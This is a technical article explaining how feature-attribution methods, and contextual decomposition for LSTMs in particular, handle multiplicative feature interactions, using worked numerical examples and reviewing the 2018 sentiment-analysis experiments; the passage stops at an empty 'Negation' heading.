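# Contextual decomposition and other methods for interpreting multiplicative feature interactions in neural networks

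## What a multiplicative interaction is and why single-feature scores miss it

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. The model takes in features, such as the words of a film review or the columns of a patient's record, and returns an output, such as a score for the label "positive". An attribution method gives each feature a number, its attribution, which measures how much that feature contributed to the output. Attributions are always relative to a point of comparison. When people blame an event on a cause, they implicitly compare it with what would have happened without the cause. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) applies the same kind of comparison to networks, using a baseline, a reference input that represents the absence of the features. The baseline might be an all-black picture for an image model, or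 a zero vector in place of each word for a text model.

Attribution is easy for a linear model because the output is a weighted sum of the features. The contribution of feature $i$ is its weight times its difference from the baseline, $\beta_i(x_i - x'_i)$. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) treats this as the canonical definition. The contributions add up exactly to the change in output between the baseline and the input, a property called completeness.

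Single-feature scores miss information when a model multiplies features together. Butler and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the weather. If its sensitivity to wind depends on the temperature, separate attributions for wind and temperature cannot show that dependence. Butler and colleagues' prototypical interaction is the product $3x_1x_2$. An interaction depends only on how the model combines the features, not on whether they are correlated in the data.

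Neural networks often multiply quantities that depend on the input. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) proposed contextual decomposition as a way to follow these products through a network.

### Where networks multiply

An ordinary layer also multiplies, but only by constants. Training fixes its weights, and at prediction time the layer multiplies the input by those weights, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a multiplicative interaction both factors depend on the input. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, write the general case for two streams of information $x$ and $z$ as

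$$f(x,z) = z^{\top}\mathbf{W}x + z^{\top}U + Vx + b.$$

An ordinary layer computes the last three terms from $x$ and $z$ placed side by side. A multiplicative interaction adds the first term, where $\mathbf{W}$ is a three-dimensional array with one weight for every combination of an element of $z$, an element of $x$ and an element of the output. Such a large array takes a lot of memory and computation, so most networks use a simpler version in which $z$ supplies a single multiplier for each element of $x$. This version is a gate, a learned value that multiplies a signal to control how much of it passes.

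The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard network for text before the transformer, has three gates. It processes a sentence one word at a time and carries two vectors forward, a cell $c_t$ and a state $h_t$. With $x_t$ for the vector that represents the $t$-th word, its six equations are

$$
\begin{aligned}
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
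i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= \tanh(c_t) \odot o_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and $c_0$ and $h_0$ are zero. The vectors $o_t$, $f_t$ and $i_t$ are the output, forget and input gates, and $g_t$ is the candidate new content. After the last word, $T$, one more matrix turns $h_T$ into a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

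Consider $i_t \odot g_t$. Both factors depend on the current word, and through $h_{t-1}$ both depend on every earlier word as well. In "not good", the trace that "not" has left in the state can shrink the gate through which "good" enters the cell, or change the content itself. The forget gate lets influence run the other way, from later words onto earlier ones. Substituting the fifth equation into itself, back to the first word, gives

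$$c_T = \sum_{s=1}^{T} \Big(\prod_{r=s+1}^{T} f_r\Big) \odot i_s \odot g_s ,$$

so every later word rescales whatever word $s$ put into the cell. For a review of 40 words, the first term of this sum has 41 factors, nearly all of them dependent on several words at once.

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, multiply twice in each attention layer. For each position in the text, the layer computes a query, a key and a value from the input. It multiplies queries by keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and multiplies the weights by the values. Many models also contain gated layers, in which one projection of the input multiplies another, for instance $(Wx) \odot \sigma(Vx)$. Newer sequence models such as Mamba and xLSTM also rely on elementwise products.

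A large enough stack of ordinary layers can approximate any continuous function, including a product, but building the product in can reduce the number of parameters needed. Jayakumar and colleagues prove that ReLU networks with multiplicative layers can represent strictly more functions exactly than ReLU networks without them. For example, an ordinary ReLU network cannot represent $x_1x_2$ exactly, because its graph consists of flat pieces and the graph of $x_1x_2$ is curved. They put little weight on this theorem, since adding a sufficiently exotic activation function would also enlarge the set of functions. Their parameter counts are more persuasive. They measured how many parameters each kind of network needed to fit a few simple functions to a mean squared error of 0.1. For gating and dot products, the count seemed to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in the ordinary network,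 but only quadratically in the multiplicative one. The ordinary network was the better choice for plain sums.

### Four scores for one product

The simplest example is $f(x_1,x_2) = x_1x_2$ at the input (2, 3) with the baseline (0, 0). The output is 6, but it is 0 if either feature is zero, so neither feature changes the output on its own.

Gradient times input scores each feature by multiplying its value by the slope of the output with respect to that feature. At (2, 3), the slopes are 3 and 2, so the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6. The scores sum to 12, which is twice the output.

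Occlusion replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value and records the drop in output. Setting either $x_1$ or $x_2$ alone to zero lowers the output by 6, so each feature again scores 6.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, averages the slope along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

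At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line, the slope with respect to $x_1$ is $3\alpha$, which averages 1.5. Multiplying by $x_1 = 2$ gives a score of 3. The slope with respect to $x_2$ is $2\alpha$, which averages 1, and multiplying by $x_2 = 3$ also gives 3. The method satisfies completeness, and the two scores sum to 6.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Write $N$ for the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$ for the model's output when the features in the set $S$ have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

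$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big].$$

The fractions are weights that average the change in output from adding feature $i$ over all the orders in which the features can be added one at a time. The product has two features, so there are two orders. In each, the first feature added changes the output by 0 and the second by 6, so each feature averages 3.

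Lundberg and Lee (2017) popularized this rule as SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They showed that Shapley values give the only explanation that adds up one number per feature and also matches the model's output, assigns zero to missing features, and never lowers a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

None of the four pairs of numbers shows that each feature is useless without the other. The additive function $1.5x_1 + x_2$ also outputs 6 at (2, 3), and its integrated gradients and Shapley values are also 3 and 3, but each of its features contributes 3 by itself. Someone who saw only these scores could not tell the two models apart, and would badly mispredict the product's output when one feature is missing.

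A better formula for single-feature scores would not fix this. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) want attributions to satisfy a property they call Sensitivity-n, which requires that for every set of $n$ features, the attributions add up to the drop in output when the whole set is replaced by the baseline. In the example, $n = 1$ requires scores of 6 and 6, but $n = 2$ requires the two scores to total 6, so no pair of scores can satisfy both. Ancona and colleagues prove that each of the five methods they study meets the condition for all $n$ only where the model behaves linearly, and there all five methods agree. Their experiments include such a case, a shallow network for film reviews in which each word contributed independently of its context. In the other experiments, occlusion was best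 at predicting the effect of removing a few features, but got steadily worse as the sets grew.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, prove a related result for smooth models. If a method satisfies completeness, respects sums of models and gives zero to features the model ignores, then under a continuity condition its distance from a simple gradient score has a bound proportional to the model's largest curvature. A product is about the simplest curved function of two variables, so the bound allows methods to disagree on it. Methods also disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

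### The interaction as a number of its own

The missing information needs a separate number. For two features, the interaction is

$$I = f(\text{both}) - f(\text{first only}) - f(\text{second only}) + f(\text{neither}),$$

where "only" means that the other feature sits at its baseline value. An equivalent reading is the effect of the first feature when the second is present, minus its effect when the second is absent. Swapping the two features changes nothing. Clinical researchers use the same contrast when they test two treatments at once, and *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* defines it with the response rates under both treatments, each alone, and neither.

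For the product, $I$ = 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6. The separate effects are zero, so the interaction is the whole output. For $1.5x_1 + x_2$, $I$ = 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0, so $I$ distinguishes the two models, which the Shapley value could not do.

It also explains the earlier scores. With two features, occlusion gives each feature its separate effect plus the full interaction, so the two scores together count the interaction twice. The Shapley value gives each feature its separate effect plus half the interaction, but this equal split is a convention. Integrated gradients make the same split for $x_1x_2$ but not in general. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline. Here too, neither feature has an effect alone, and the interaction is 1. The Shapley value gives ½ to each feature, while integrated gradients give all of it to $x_1$, the number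 that limits the result. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

With three or more features, the question becomes which sets of features interact. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) defines a set of features as interacting if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the set. Under this definition, a three-way interaction can exist only if all three pairs inside it also interact. This test gives a yes-or-no answer for the function as a whole. Interaction indices measure the size of the joint effect at a particular input by extending the four-term difference to larger sets.

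### Dependence on the baseline

The test above classes $x_1x_2$ as an interaction whatever the baseline, but the size of the interaction depends on the baseline. If the input stays at (2, 3) and the baseline moves to (1, 1), the baseline output becomes 1 and the change to explain is 5. Raising the first feature alone gives $f(2,1) = 2$, a separate effect of 1. Raising the second alone gives $f(1,3) = 3$, a separate effect of 2. The interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2.

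The same numbers come out of plain algebra. Write each factor as its baseline value plus a change and multiply out:

$$(1+1)(1+2) = 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 1 + 1\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 2 .$$

The four cross-terms are, in order, the baseline output, the two separate effects and the interaction. When the baseline was zero, the first three were also zero, so only the interaction remained.

| Method | Scores, baseline (0, 0) | Sum | Scores, baseline (1, 1) | Sum |
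|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times distance from baseline | 6 and 6 | 12 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| Occlusion | 6 and 6 | 12 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| Shapley value | 3 and 3 | 6 | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| *Change in output to explain* | | *6* | | *5* |

A baseline that matches the input in one feature can make the interaction $I$ zero. With a baseline of (2, 0), the first feature does not change, so the second receives the full attribution of 6.

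*Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) finds the same ambiguity in a standard statistical model, $a + bX_1 + cX_2 + dX_1X_2$. Centring the variables differently leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the main effects. If $X_2$ is centred at $\beta$, for instance, the main effect of $X_1$ becomes $b + d\beta$. Some centres make the main effects disappear. For example, $1 + x_1 + x_2 + x_1x_2$ equals $(1+x_1)(1+x_2)$, so centring both variables at $-1$ leaves only an interaction. Centring each variable on its mean does not resolve the ambiguity, and the paper proposes choosing the centres that minimise the interaction's variance across the data. That rule is sensible for describing a function over a whole population, but it does not define what "absent" should mean for one word in one sentence.

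Zero is often a poor baseline. Zero degrees Celsius and zero degrees Fahrenheit are different temperatures, and *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that the choice of units should not affect an attribution. Converting the baseline along with the input keeps the attribution the same, but using 0 in both units leaves the baseline unconverted.

SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, avoids a fixed baseline by taking the output for a set of known features to be the model's average over the data given those features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can give credit to features the model ignores. Their toy model computes $y^2$ and ignores $x$, but in their data $x = 5$ occurs only together with $y = 5$, and at that input the two features receive 11.25 each. In a linear model of diabetes that used three of the ten available features, the method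 gave non-zero scores to the other seven. A fixed baseline avoids this problem, but it has to be chosen, and the uniqueness proof for the Shapley value does not help with the choice because it takes the function $v$ as given. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

### Dependence on the output scale

The interaction also depends on the scale of the output, even when the model and inputs stay the same. The logarithm of a product is a sum, $\log x_1x_2 = \log x_1 + \log x_2$, so for positive inputs and a positive baseline the interaction on the log scale is zero. From (1, 1) to (2, 3) it is $\log 6 - \log 2 - \log 3 + \log 1 = 0$.

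In clinical trials, whether two treatments interact can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose the response rate is 10% with no treatment, 20% with treatment A, 30% with B and 60% with both. In percentage points, the treatments interact, because their combined effect is 20 points larger than the sum of their separate effects. In risk ratios, they don't, because A doubles the rate, B triples it and the two together multiply it by six. In odds ratios, they interact again, because the combined odds ratio is about 1.56 times the product of the separate ones. *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* lists all three as legitimate definitions of interaction.

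Interactions in a classifier are usually measured on either logits or probabilities, and the two can give different results. If two words each add 2 to a starting logit of 0, they don't interact on the logit scale. The probabilities are 0.50 with neither word, 0.88 with either one and 0.98 with both, which gives an interaction of −0.28 on the probability scale. The second word adds little to the probability because it is already close to 1. With a starting logit of −4, the same two words have an interaction of +0.28 on the probability scale. Probabilities can also be additive when the corresponding logits are not, as with 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes the same problem in psychology experiments with yes-or-no answers.

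Attribution methods differ in which output scale they explain. Murdoch and colleagues score phrases by their contribution to the logits, but they compare their method with one that uses the gradient of the probability and another that uses the change in log-probability. Some of the disagreement between such methods may come from the difference in scale alone.

High confidence makes the problem worse. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) examines decision models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95. Explaining the probability itself compresses the attributions in these cases, so the paper computes Shapley values for the log-odds of the predicted class instead, using the same model queries. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of 0 and 1, so the probabilities need clipping, but varying the clipping threshold from 0.00001 to 0.001 did not change the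 ranking of words.

Some reported interactions depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, looked for genetic scores that act differently in men and women across 32 traits and found 188 significant interactions. Taking the logarithm of the trait eliminated 23.4% of them, and 46.3% disappeared under some power transformation. Interactions for height were among those that disappeared. Genetic effects on height seem to multiply, and a variant that adds 1% to height adds more centimetres to a taller person. Most of the interactions for testosterone remained under every transformation tried.

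Some interactions survive any strictly increasing transformation of the output. If a feature raises the output when a second feature is absent and lowers it when the second is present, no such transformation can make the two effects equal. For example, a word that raises a sentiment score on its own may lower it after "not". The interaction in a product measured from zero also survives. The first feature has no effect when the second is absent and a positive effect when it is present, and no strictly increasing function that is finite at zero can turn that into a sum. The logarithm could remove the interaction measured from (1, 1) only because each feature already had an effect of its own there.

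## Contextual decomposition of recurrent networks, 2018

Measuring the interaction $I$ takes four runs of the model, three of them on altered inputs. Contextual decomposition (CD), which Murdoch and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2018, leaves the input unchanged and works on the network's internal values. Given a trained LSTM, a sentence and a phrase chosen from it, CD splits the logit of each class into two parts. The own part is what the phrase contributed by itself, and the remainder is everything else, including what the phrase contributed jointly with the words around it.

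CD grew out of a method that scored only single words. *Interpretable deep learning for natural language processing* (Murdoch, 2019) describes this method, cell decomposition, which Murdoch developed with Arthur Szlam. They searched for phrases whose words consistently scored high and turned each phrase into a rule, so that any review containing the phrase received the phrase's label. The rules classified 76.2% of short film reviews correctly, compared with 87.3% for the LSTM. Some errors came from ignoring context. For example, the rules treated "gets the job done" as a sign of a positive review, so they misclassified "Still, it gets the job done — a sleepy afternoon rental", which the LSTM correctly classified as negative.

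### Two parts of every activation

Suppose the phrase runs from word $q$ to word $r$. After each word $t$, CD writes the LSTM's state and cell as sums,

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t, \qquad c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t ,$$

where $\beta_t$ and $\beta^c_t$ are the own parts and $\gamma_t$ and $\gamma^c_t$ the remainders. All four vectors start at zero, and CD updates them alongside the LSTM's ordinary computation. The own parts stay at zero until the phrase begins. After the phrase ends they keep changing, because every later step of the LSTM rescales what the phrase left in the cell.

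Sums are easy to split. The input gate, for example, applies a sigmoid to $W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i$. The matrix $V_i$ multiplies the two parts of $h_{t-1}$ separately, so the sum has four terms: $W_i x_t$, $V_i\beta_{t-1}$, $V_i\gamma_{t-1}$ and $b_i$. The current word's term, $W_i x_t$, counts towards the phrase's own part, $\beta$, if the word is in the phrase, and towards the remainder, $\gamma$, otherwise. The bias $b_i$ is a learned constant that belongs to no word. The nonlinear sigmoid and tanh functions, and the products that come after them, are harder to split.

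### Linearising the sigmoid and tanh

Linearisation rewrites a nonlinear function of a sum as a sum of contributions, one per term:

$$\tanh(y_1 + \dots + y_N) = L(y_1) + \dots + L(y_N).$$

One way to find the contributions is to add the terms one at a time and credit each with the change it makes. Cell decomposition worked like this, because words come in an order. The terms inside a gate have no natural order, and the order affects the result. Tanh flattens out away from zero, so a term makes less difference when the sum is already large. Murdoch and colleagues therefore average each term's contribution over all possible orders. For two terms this gives

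$$L(y_1) = \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1) - \tanh(0)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\tanh(y_1+y_2) - \tanh(y_2)\big].$$

For example, $\tanh(1-2)$ equals −0.762. Adding the 1 first changes the result from 0 to 0.762. Adding it second changes the result from $\tanh(-2) = -0.964$ to −0.762, an increase of 0.202. The table shows the change from each term in both orders.

| Order | Contribution of 1 | Contribution of −2 |
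|---|---|---|
| 1 first, then −2 | 0.762 | −1.523 |
| −2 first, then 1 | 0.202 | −0.964 |
| *Average* | *0.482* | *−1.244* |

The averages sum to −0.762, as they should. They are Shapley values, with the terms of the sum as the players and zero as the baseline. A gate has at most four terms, and so at most 24 orders, so averaging over them takes little computation.

A term's contribution can lie outside the range of the function. In tanh(1 − 2), the −2 contributes −1.244, although tanh never goes below −1. A contribution also depends on the other terms, so the 1 contributes 0.482 next to −2 but would contribute 0.762 by itself. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes, 2019) avoids the word "linearising" because the functions $L$ are still nonlinear.

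The sigmoid needs one more rule. It equals 0.5 at zero, so contributions that count changes from zero add up to 0.5 less than the gate's value. The missing 0.5 has to go somewhere, and in practice it goes to the bias. Murdoch and colleagues saw better results when the bias always came first in the order, a choice that Jumelet and colleagues later disputed. INK Lab's *hierarchical explanation neural sequence models* (2020), a code repository from the University of Southern California, includes a copy of Murdoch's program that follows this rule. If $u$ is the phrase's term, $v$ the term from outside the phrase and $b$ the bias, the program computes

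$$L(b) = \sigma(b), \qquad L(u) = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(u+b) - \sigma(b)\big] + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(u+v+b) - \sigma(v+b)\big],$$

and $v$ receives what is left of $\sigma(u+v+b)$.

### Multiplying out the products

After linearisation, each gate is a sum of contributions from the phrase, the outside words and the bias. For the input gate $i_t$, these are $i_\beta$, $i_\gamma$ and $i_b$, and the same subscripts apply to the forget gate $f_t$ and the candidate content $g_t$. The product $i_t \odot g_t$ in the cell update therefore expands into nine cross-terms, which CD assigns as follows.

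| | $g_\beta$ (phrase) | $g_\gamma$ (outside) | $g_b$ (bias) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $i_\beta$ (phrase) | own part | remainder | own part |
| $i_\gamma$ (outside) | remainder | remainder | remainder |
| $i_b$ (bias) | own part | remainder | remainder |

A cross-term goes to the phrase's own part if it includes a contribution from the phrase and none from outside it. Biases count as neutral, so the product of the phrase's contribution and a bias also goes to the phrase's own part. The product of two biases includes no contribution from the phrase, so it goes to the remainder.

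The forget product, $f_t \odot c_{t-1}$, follows the same principle. The old cell has two parts, so there are six cross-terms, and the own part receives $f_\beta \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$ and $f_b \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$. Everything that involves $\gamma^c_{t-1}$ goes to the remainder, and so does $f_\gamma \odot \beta^c_{t-1}$, the effect of outside words on how much of the phrase the cell retains. By Jumelet and colleagues' count, five of the fifteen cross-terms go to the own part. Together they give

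$$\beta^c_t = (f_\beta + f_b)\odot\beta^c_{t-1} + i_\beta \odot (g_\beta + g_b) + i_b \odot g_\beta ,$$

and the remainder is $\gamma^c_t = c_t - \beta^c_t$.

To illustrate these rules, suppose an LSTM whose cell holds a single number has processed "not" and is now processing "good". Its input gate receives 1 from "good", −2 from the earlier "not" and 1 from the bias. These sum to 0, so the gate's value is 0.5. The candidate content comes from "good" alone and equals $\tanh(1) = 0.762$. Ignoring what was already in the cell, the update adds 0.5 × 0.762 = 0.381.

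When the phrase is "good", linearising the gate assigns 0.190 to "good", −0.421 to "not" and 0.731 to the bias. The own part is then (0.190 + 0.731) × 0.762 = 0.702. The remainder is −0.421 × 0.762 = −0.321, the amount "not" removed by partly closing the gate. CD therefore reports a strong contribution of 0.702 from "good", even though only 0.381 reached the cell.

The own part differs slightly from what "good" would have added without "not". In that case the gate would have been at $\sigma(2) = 0.881$, and the update would have added 0.671. The linearisation averages over orders, including one in which "not" is already present, so the score of "good" still depends somewhat on its context. Later critics took up this weakness.

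### From the cell to the phrase score

When the LSTM computes its state from the cell, CD linearises the tanh with the two-term formula and leaves the output gate whole:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(\beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t) = \underbrace{o_t \odot L(\beta^c_t)}_{\beta_t} + \underbrace{o_t \odot L(\gamma^c_t)}_{\gamma_t} .$$

Murdoch and colleagues did not split the output gate as they did the forget gate, only because they found that doing so did not improve the results. This choice fits poorly with the rule for the other gates. The output gate depends on every word up to $t$, so a word outside the phrase can close it and shrink the phrase's own part, whereas CD assigns the loss to the remainder if the same word closes the forget gate.

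The logits then split in the same way. With $W$ for the classifier's matrix,

$$W h_T = W\beta_T + W\gamma_T .$$

The phrase score is $W\beta_T$, one number for each class. In a two-class model, Murdoch and colleagues take the difference between the two numbers. Since the score is on the logit scale, it can be interpreted in the same way as a logistic regression coefficient.

CD needs no extra training, and each pass through the sentence scores one phrase. Scoring all 820 phrases of consecutive words in a 40-word sentence therefore takes 820 passes. The method also extends to LSTMs with several layers. Jumelet and colleagues used it on a two-layer language model by passing the phrase's own part and the remainder up to the next layer as well as forward to the next word.

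### An exact sum and a chosen split

The phrase's own part and the remainder add up to the logit exactly, apart from the classifier's final bias if it has one. A code comment in INK Lab's repository recommends checking this sum as a sanity check. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *Word Interdependence Exposes How LSTMs Compose Representations*, ran such a check on their own models and found a relative error below 0.00001. They also point out that a correct sum does not show that credit is divided correctly between the phrase and its interactions.

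Any division passes the check, including one that credits every phrase with zero. The check would also miss a misprint found in both Murdoch's thesis and Saphra and Lopez, which print the two-term linearisation with $y_1$ where the final $y_2$ should be. The terms in $y_1$ then cancel, and each contribution becomes half of the total change, whatever the two terms are. In the example of $\tanh(1-2)$, the 1 and the −2 would both receive −0.381. The sum would still be −0.762, so a program with this error would pass.

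The check also does not detect some real differences between versions of CD. The equations in the 2018 paper linearise the current word separately from the earlier words of the phrase, while INK Lab's copy of the program adds the two together first. The paper always assigns the product of two biases to the remainder, but the program assigns it to the own part at every step inside the phrase. Each version yields an exact decomposition, but their phrase scores generally differ, so a CD score is fully specified only when the rules used to compute it are also given.

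### The interaction score

To measure how two parts of a phrase interact, Murdoch and colleagues compute three CD scores. For two groups of words $A$ and $B$, the interaction score is

$$W\beta_T(A \cup B) - W\beta_T(A) - W\beta_T(B),$$

the score of the whole phrase minus the scores of its two parts.

The function $(x_1+1)(x_2+1)$ shows what this measures. It resembles a gate product in which each factor has a bias of 1, but without a sigmoid or tanh, so it needs no linearisation. At the input (2, 3) the output is 12, and multiplying out gives

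$$x_1x_2 + x_1 + x_2 + 1 = 6 + 2 + 3 + 1 .$$

When the phrase is $x_1$, its own part is 2, the product of $x_1$ and the other factor's bias. The term $x_1x_2$ goes into the remainder because it involves a feature outside the phrase. The same rules apply to other phrases.

| Phrase | Own part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2 | 10 |
| $x_2$ | 3 | 9 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 11 | 1 |

The interaction score is 11 − 2 − 3 = 6, which equals $x_1x_2$. The product of the two biases, 1, stays in the remainder even when the phrase covers the whole input. The four-term difference with a zero baseline gives the same interaction, 12 − 3 − 4 + 1 = 6.

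The single-feature scores sum to 5, far short of the output, because CD deliberately gives the interaction to neither feature and reports it only for the pair. Its single-word scores therefore do not satisfy completeness, meaning that they do not add up to the prediction. Shapley values split the interaction equally, which gives 5 and 6 for the same function.

In the cell that read "not good", the own part is 0.702 for "good" and 0 for "not", because "not" acted only by closing the gate on the content of "good". The own part of the pair is the cell's full value, 0.381. Subtracting the two words' own parts from this gives an interaction score of −0.321, which isolates the effect of the negation.

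The interaction score can miss interactions that arise in the tanh rather than in a product. Ignoring the output gate, suppose a cell holds 1 from one word, −2 from another and nothing else. CD scores the words at 0.482 and −1.244 and the pair at −0.762, which is their sum, so the interaction score is exactly zero. The four-term difference is −0.762 − 0.762 + 0.964 + 0 = −0.559, so the words do interact by the usual definition. The linearisation has split this interaction equally between their individual scores. CD therefore keeps interactions from gate products separate but shares out those from the squashing functions.

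Saphra and Lopez rescale the interaction score so that they can compare phrases whose scores differ in size. With $v$ for the vector of CD scores over all the model's outputs, they define the interdependence of $A$ and $B$ as

$$\frac{\lVert v_{A\cup B} - (v_A + v_B)\rVert}{\lVert v_{A\cup B}\rVert},$$

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. The measure is zero when the two contributions simply add.

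Saphra and Lopez used contextual decomposition (CD) to study how language models learn long-range rules such as "either … or". They trained models on an artificial text of a million tokens with a vocabulary of 1,000. In this text, an opening symbol was always followed by a closing symbol a fixed number of tokens later. In one version, the sequences between the two symbols also appeared often elsewhere in the text. Models trained on this version failed to predict the closing symbol when the sequence in between was new. CD scores for the opening symbol alone still pointed to the closing symbol at the right position, so the models had learned the connection. Saphra and Lopez attribute the failure to interactions between the opening symbol and the familiar sequences, and interdependence between the two was much higher in these models. In English text, they found higher interdependence between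 words with a close grammatical link.

### The 2018 tests on single words

Murdoch and colleagues tested CD on sentiment analysis, the task of classifying reviews as positive or negative. They trained a one-layer LSTM on each of two datasets. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains film reviews of 2 to 52 words, with sentiment labels for each review and for the phrases within it. The LSTM trained on SST classified 87.2% of reviews correctly. The Yelp dataset has 560,000 training reviews and 38,000 test reviews, with four or five stars counting as positive and one or two as negative. The LSTM trained on it had an error rate of 4.6%. Yelp reviews average 160 words, but to save computation the researchers tested CD on a random subset of reviews with at most 40 words.

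Murdoch and colleagues compared CD with gradient times input, integrated gradients, cell decomposition and occlusion, which the paper calls "leave one out". For every method except CD and occlusion, they scored a phrase by summing the scores of its words. Integrated gradients was difficult to set up. After consulting the method's inventors, they chose a row of full stops as the baseline and rescaled the scores within each review. They still had to leave out about 6% of the Yelp reviews because of numerical problems.

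For single words, they compared each method's scores with the coefficients of a logistic regression trained on the same reviews. The first two columns of the table give the correlations, and the last column gives the results of a test on longer phrases.

| Method | Word correlation, SST | Word correlation, Yelp | Phrase separation, SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.375 | 0.336 | 0.61 |
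| Occlusion | 0.510 | 0.358 | 0.58 |
| Cell decomposition | 0.490 | 0.560 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.724 | 0.471 | 0.33 |
| CD | 0.758 | 0.520 | 0.74 |

CD came first on SST and second on Yelp, where cell decomposition, the method it was meant to improve on, came first. Each correlation comes from a single trained LSTM, without a margin of error, so CD's lead of 0.034 over integrated gradients on SST is weak evidence that it scores words better.

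A high correlation with logistic regression coefficients partly measures how well an attribution method removes context. Murdoch and colleagues regard the coefficients of an accurate logistic regression as a gold standard for interpretability, and theirs was 83.2% accurate on SST. The LSTM was more accurate because it handled some reviews differently, presumably by using context, yet the test penalizes the attribution method for every such difference. If an LSTM handles "not good" correctly, removing "good" may barely change its output, and occlusion will give "good" a score near zero. That score describes the LSTM accurately but disagrees with the coefficient of "good". CD moves most of the effect of "not" into the remainder, so its score for "good" is closer to the coefficient.

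### Phrases that disagree with their context

The stronger results concern phrases whose sentiment differs from that of the surrounding text. One Yelp review contains the negative phrase "used to be my favorite", which includes the positive word "favorite", whose coefficient in the logistic regression is in the 93rd percentile. All four other methods scored the word as neutral or negative in this phrase, while CD scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The results for "not worth the time" were similar.

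To find more such cases, Murdoch and colleagues searched the Yelp reviews for phrases of up to five words that had a strong sentiment but contained a shorter phrase with a strong opposite sentiment. They measured sentiment with a logistic regression on short word sequences. They then plotted the distributions of each method's scores for the positive and negative shorter phrases. The two distributions were clearly separate with CD but almost identical with the other four methods, whose scores therefore hardly indicated a shorter phrase's sentiment.

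A second search, on SST, selected longer phrases that made up between one third and two thirds of a review and had the opposite label to the whole review. One review says that the actress Robin Tunney is easy to love, "but it gets harder and harder to understand her choices". Only CD scored the first half as positive.

The last column of the table gives the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures this separation over all the phrases found. It is the largest value, over all thresholds, of the share of negative phrases that score below the threshold minus the share of positive phrases that do. A value of 1 means that the scores separate the two groups completely. CD reached 0.74, while cell decomposition scored 0 because it tended to give the negative phrases higher scores than the positive ones.

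Integrated gradients gave a negative score to 87% of the positive phrases, but these scores may still be accurate about the model. By completeness, integrated gradients must distribute the whole change in output over the words, including the effects of interactions. When a review changes sentiment at "but", some of the reversal can be attributed to the praise before it. The SST label describes the sentiment of the phrase read by itself, so the test favors methods that recover this context-free sentiment, as CD tries to do with the part it attributes to the phrase alone.

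A much simpler method with the same aim is to give the LSTM the phrase alone and read off its logits. Murdoch and colleagues did not compare CD with this method. Their results show that CD recovers the sentiment of a phrase better than four methods that were mostly designed for single words, but they don't show how much the decomposition itself adds.

The ranking of the other methods changed between the word and phrase tests. Gradient times input had the lowest word correlation on both datasets but came second on phrases, while integrated gradients fell from second on SST words to fourth on SST phrases. Murdoch and colleagues took CD's strong results on both tests as evidence that it was superior. The change in ranking means that agreement with a linear model on words is a poor guide to a method's performance on phrases.

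### Negation

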